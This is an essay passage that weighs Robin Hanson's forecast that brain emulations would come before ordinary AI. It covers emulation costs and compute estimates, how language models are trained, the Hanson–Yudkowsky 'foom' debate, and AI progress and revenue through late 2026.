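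The LessWrong essay estimates that imaging alone would cost about $100 billion for a human brain with electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with expansion microscopy. The lower figure assumes that someone combines the best existing tissue preparation with much faster microscopes, which cannot yet resolve fine enough detail. These numbers are very rough, and the author worked them out with help from the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a thousand times as much as images of a mouse brain.

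The amount of computing needed depends much more on the cell model. The first two rows of this table scale up mouse figures from Zanichelli and colleagues to 86 billion neurons. The other two are rough estimates for the networks that copied the layer 5 neuron, assuming two operations per trainable number in each simulated millisecond. A chip here means one that performs 10^15 operations per second, as in the calculation for the Fox bet.

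| Cell model | Operations per second per neuron | Operations per second for a human brain | Chips needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point, similar to integrate-and-fire | 3 × 10^5 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 26 |
| Five compartments | 4 × 10^6 | 3.4 × 10^17 | 340 |
| ELM neuron, branch variant with 8,104 trainable numbers | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1,400 |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.7 million |

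The last two rows overstate the computing power needed, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum and probably simpler than a layer 5 neuron. Even so, Hanson was right that a better cell model can reduce it enormously.

At the top of the table, simplifying the cell model reduces the hardware needed by much less than it reduces the arithmetic, because the brain also has to fit in memory. At 15 kilobytes per neuron for the point model and 30 for the five-compartment one, a human brain takes up 1.3 or 2.6 petabytes. A leading chip of 2025 holds 288 gigabytes, so storage alone requires about 4,500 or 9,000 chips. The five-compartment model does 13 times as much arithmetic but needs only twice as many chips for storage. Simplifying the cells further would save little memory, presumably because most of it describes connections. The chips must also exchange spikes constantly, and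 Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, the most the paper allows for, each hour it experienced would cost $4,000 to $16,000. That price would have to fall about a hundredfold before emulations could compete with ordinary professionals.

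Scale is no longer the obstacle. Lu and colleagues have already run a network with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of graphics chips. However, no human connectome was available, so the network does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

### What is still missing

The evidence supports Hanson well for the signals that pass into and out of a cell over a fraction of a second. A few equations and several thousand numbers can model these signals in one of the most elaborate neurons in the cortex, and much cruder model cells are enough to predict many of a fly's reflexes. Some critics never accepted that this much detail could be enough. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes from 2014, cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that an emulation would have to simulate molecules and was therefore infeasible. The fly results make his view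 look too pessimistic for fast signalling.

A cell's state also changes slowly, as synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours and new ones form over days and weeks. An em without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, but it could not form new memories, so it could hardly hold a job. Researchers have rules that reproduce some of these changes under laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows whether the rules hold in normal life. The slow changes may be harder to model than fast signalling. People can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still talk and think, which suggests that fast signalling is robust, but a common sedative or a night without sleep disrupts memory.

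These rules are also hard to measure because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each sample only once. The essay suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining them at set times. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 to $10 billion. No one knows how many would be needed. In Hanson's favour, researchers would mostly have to pay for this only once, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in how their cells learn.

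Even with a perfect theory of cells, an em's makers would still have to set each cell's parameters. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly one percent of the brain, and the light used for recording cannot reach the deeper parts. In humans it is around a hundred neurons at a time, during surgery. An em's makers would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its shape, chemistry and connections, which nobody can yet do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

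Emulation researchers' forecasts run from the middle of this century to its end. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, gives a median of 2064 for when the technology will first be available, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, is more optimistic. In an article quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, he suggests about a billion dollars for a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. Both dates assume that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The essay that quotes him takes the human date to mean a generic brain that cannot learn, so a working copy of a particular person would come later.

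Advanced AI could shorten all this by taking over the proofreading, the software and the design of experiments. Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many involving living tissue. The essay estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need about a year or more, because neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature and the method would have to work on mice before anyone scanned a person.

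## How deep learning got there without a model of the brain

Hanson expected ordinary AI to develop slowly because people would first have to find algorithms for nearly everything useful that a brain does. The engineers who built today's language models skipped most of that work. They wrote a program that learns and trained it on an enormous amount of text instead of working out the details themselves.

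### How a language model is made

A large language model is a network that predicts text. Its makers go through roughly these steps:

1. They collect trillions of words of text and computer code and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. They choose an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that turns a string of tokens into a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models use some version of the transformer. Each of its layers combines information from earlier tokens and then passes the result through a small network.
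3. They fill in the plan with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. These start out random, so the first predictions are worthless.
4. A program runs the network on real text and scores each prediction. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss is −log *p*. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.9.
5. For each weight *w*, the program works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is *w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the text runs out.
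6. The makers train the network further on examples of good answers, and on tasks that a person or program can score, so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely.

People who train a language model have to understand the architecture, the loss and the update rule, and they need a lot of practical knowledge about data and hardware. But they don't choose the individual weights, and usually nobody can say afterwards what a particular weight does. Grammar, chess openings and the habits of Python programmers end up in the weights because they help predict the next token.

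Hanson's case for ems relied on the idea that people could build one without understanding how a mind works. They would only have to understand the cell models and measure the wiring. Language models can also be built without understanding how a mind works, because their makers understand the training method and optimisation finds the weights. Emulation therefore loses the advantage that Hanson thought was unique to it.

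### Simpler by which measure

The learning program can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains a small language model and generates text with it. The file includes a network similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, the code that calculates the slopes in step 5, and the rule that updates the weights. These are the core idea, and Karpathy describes everything else as "just efficiency". But that includes the huge amount of engineering behind a commercial model, such as the software that cleans its data and spreads the training over thousands of chips.

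The finished network, however, can be very large. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. It is one of the largest such models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Kimi Team's *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, because layers that contain 896 specialised subnetworks send each token to only a few of them.

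A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 60 synapses for every parameter in Kimi K3. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. A description of the brain's synapses would take about 2 petabytes, more than 350 times as much. But training would have to find far fewer numbers for an em than for Kimi K3. The small ELM model of a cortical neuron has 8,104 trained parameters. If an em needed a separate model of that size for each of 3,000 cell types, which is only an assumption, training would have to find about 24 million numbers in all.

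| What is counted | Brain emulation | Language model | Which is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must work out | Equations for every type of cell, including rules for memory that nobody has yet | A learning program with a core of about 200 lines, plus much engineering | Language model, so far |
| What training must find | About 24 million numbers, on the assumption above | 2.8 trillion numbers | Emulation |
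| What a scanner must measure | About 170 trillion synapses | Nothing | Language model |
| Storage for the result | About 2 petabytes | About 5.6 terabytes | Language model |

Hanson could still win his closing bet, which compares one cell with one whole brain. The ELM neuron has about 350 million times fewer trainable numbers than Kimi K3, and its equations fit in a few lines. But an em also needs the wiring and the rules by which synapses change, which are hard to get. Obtaining an em's numbers takes microscope time and proofreading, whereas a language model's take computing time, which has become cheap and plentiful.

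Kimi K3 cannot do everything a person can, and parameters are not equivalent to synapses, so its size doesn't show how complex a full substitute for a brain must be. But a network 60 times as large would not need a learning program 60 times as long.

### Whether intelligence is essentially simple

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky the view that intelligence is essentially simple. The two had argued about this since 2008 in the "foom" debate, which was about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. A 2023 LessWrong essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared their predictions, drawn from some 700 pages of the debate, with events.

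Yudkowsky said that about ten deep insights, perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe one from 1996. Hanson thought that powerful insights were rare and that most tools also need thousands of small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he described intelligence as having many tools, none of them fully general, and said that even insects solve many small, messy problems that AI researchers could not. In an earlier conversation with Open Philanthropy, he compared mental skills to industries. Google's advances in software, he said, gave it a large advantage in its own industry but did not let it outcompete every firm in the world.

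Deep learning fits parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's accounts. The same architecture handles text, speech and images, and an improvement to it tends to help with all three, so it is much more general than Hanson's comparison with industries would suggest. But it also took vast computing power, which Yudkowsky had thought unnecessary. According to the LessWrong essay, the computing used in machine-learning runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. Those 16 doublings amount to about a 65,000-fold increase. Hanson was right to say in the debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

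Their disagreement over Cyc bears more directly on ems. Cyc is a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, and it now holds about 25 million statements. Hanson considered it promising, while Yudkowsky expected nothing from it. Hanson's argument assumes that ordinary AI is much like Cyc, in that people have to supply the content themselves. Learned systems have surpassed Cyc at almost everything. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from many such cases. As Buchanan (2026) summarises it in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, general learning methods that use more and more computation beat attempts to build in human expertise. Her clearest example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and overtook programs built on expert knowledge. She adds that no known law of nature guarantees further gains from scale.

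The LessWrong essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slightly better record overall but sides with Yudkowsky on whether AI would come before ems. It counts this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men gave very wide ranges for when either technology would arrive and Hanson had called ems only marginally more likely to come first. One reader suspected that the essay interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Another thought that if people still argue over how a prediction turned out, it may have been closer to astrology than forecasting. That complaint is fair for "few insights", which either side can interpret in its own favour, but less so for the order of AI and ems, because the two men named different technologies as more likely to come first.

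Another dispute was over how simple modern AI is. The essay cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A reader replied that the main difference seemed to be more computing power, and that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy fixes that later builders remove. Karpathy's file is an example of such simplification, though for a much weaker model than GPT-4.

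Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, explains in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* how intelligence could be easy to build even if brains are too complicated to understand. He starts with a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson let simulated evolution design a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, but it used its parts in such odd ways that it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects evolved brains to be full of similar tricks. For instance, biologists have mapped the wiring of some thirty neurons that control a crustacean's stomach and still cannot fully explain how they work, even though the neurons only produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code.

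Byrnes concludes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write a program to do the same thing without copying the circuit's method. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform system for learning and prediction. He is less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where evolution may have produced instincts that have no simple explanation. On this view, finding the cortex's learning algorithm is far easier than explaining everything it learns or every detail of the neurons that run it. He expected human-level AI before mind uploading, but called his confidence that people already vaguely understood the cortex's algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

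One of Byrnes's readers noticed that Byrnes's argument resembles Hanson's own rule about signal processors. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to whole circuits, arguing that people can ignore a circuit's neurons if they can get its useful output another way. Hanson's rule does not require the simplifying to stop at the cell. Deep learning has since gone further than Byrnes proposed, because its engineers did not work out the purpose of each circuit either. They chose a broad task, prediction, and training produced whatever internal machinery helped.

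### Hanson's forecasts of pace

In the post, Hanson cited the pace of progress that AI researchers reported in their own subfields. At that pace, their median forecast of forty years would become 200 to 400 years. Hanson was still using this reasoning in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He saw the deep learning boom as the latest in a series of booms going back to the 1930s, each driven by impressive demonstrations. He argued that if researchers were only halfway after seventy years, they were very unlikely to finish in the next five. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expected the next great speed-up of the world economy "sometime in the next few centuries".

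Progress since then has been faster than even the researchers whom Hanson considered optimistic expected. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

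Hanson's extrapolation probably failed because it assumed progress would continue at the pace of the past twenty years, even though the computing used in machine-learning runs had begun to double every six months. Reports from individual subfields were also a poor guide to a method that applied to many of them. A specialist in translation could accurately describe two decades of slow progress and have no way to know that a general text predictor would soon do the job better.

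Hanson backed his doubts about language models with a bet that the GPT line would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Sherwood News' *The AI revenue race heats up* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, took in $3.7 billion in 2024 alone. For Hanson to win, more than 70 percent of that revenue would have had to come from something other than GPT models. When Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models* closed, 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1 percent chance. So he lost on the terms of the bet, though there seems to be no public record of a payment.

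OpenAI's revenue has since grown, reaching $13.1 billion in 2025, according to a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that cites CNBC. Todd writes that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. These sales are harder for Hanson to dismiss than a demonstration, because customers are paying for the work.

### What AI has and has not done by late 2026

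AI systems solved 40 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In August 2025, Todd had expected 32 percent by the end of 2026. AI has also become better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task the best AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

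The economy has changed much less. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for only 5.7 percent of work tasks. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. Models have improved a good deal since the spring, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that they still struggle with complex real-world work. Researchers have tried to measure the problem with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

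This is the best remaining evidence for Hanson's view of ordinary AI. He warned in 2019 that people impressed by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, overlooked how many simplifying assumptions made Go easier than most jobs. Mathematics resembles Go in that a computer can check a proof, so training can reward success. Running a café has no such clear measure of success. People still do most paid work, and a system that solves open problems in mathematics may lack many ordinary skills an em would have from its first day.

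For ems to come first, though, those gaps would have to last until someone builds a working em, which even optimistic emulation researchers place decades away. MIT FutureTech notes evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already observed that Hanson's scenario looked less likely than it had in 2008, because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading.

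### What models inherit from people

Hanson also favoured ems because they would inherit the detail that human minds and cultures have accumulated. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he said that if people with somewhat better brains started over alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more to build on. Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without most of this accumulated detail. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge without studying any human games.

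But Go has fixed rules, and a program can generate all the practice it needs. DeepMind's system for the more complicated game StarCraft II started from records of human play, and general language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than for the architecture. Human content has proved very valuable to AI, much as Hanson said, but he did not foresee that ordinary AI would get so much of it so easily, from text already on computers.

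Inheriting from people in this way differs from emulating a brain. An em's parts correspond to one person's cells, so it should keep that person's memories. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, and its weights don't correspond to anyone's neurons. Training rewards it for predicting what people wrote, whatever internal method it uses, so two models can write equally convincing English while doing quite different calculations. An em would fail as a copy if it got the right answers by a different method from the original brain's.

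People never write down much of what they know, such as how to swing an axe or calm a crying baby. An accurate em would have whatever its original knew of this, while a language model has only what people happened to describe or what its makers can teach it by other means. If ordinary AI struggles with messy jobs because it lacks this unwritten knowledge, ems would have a real advantage over it once they existed.

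In terms of the old-software comparison Hanson gave Horgan, training on human text is an automated version of watching a program and writing a new one that behaves the same way. It copies behaviour from the outside, and Hanson's forecast depended on this being too hard to do for a whole mind.
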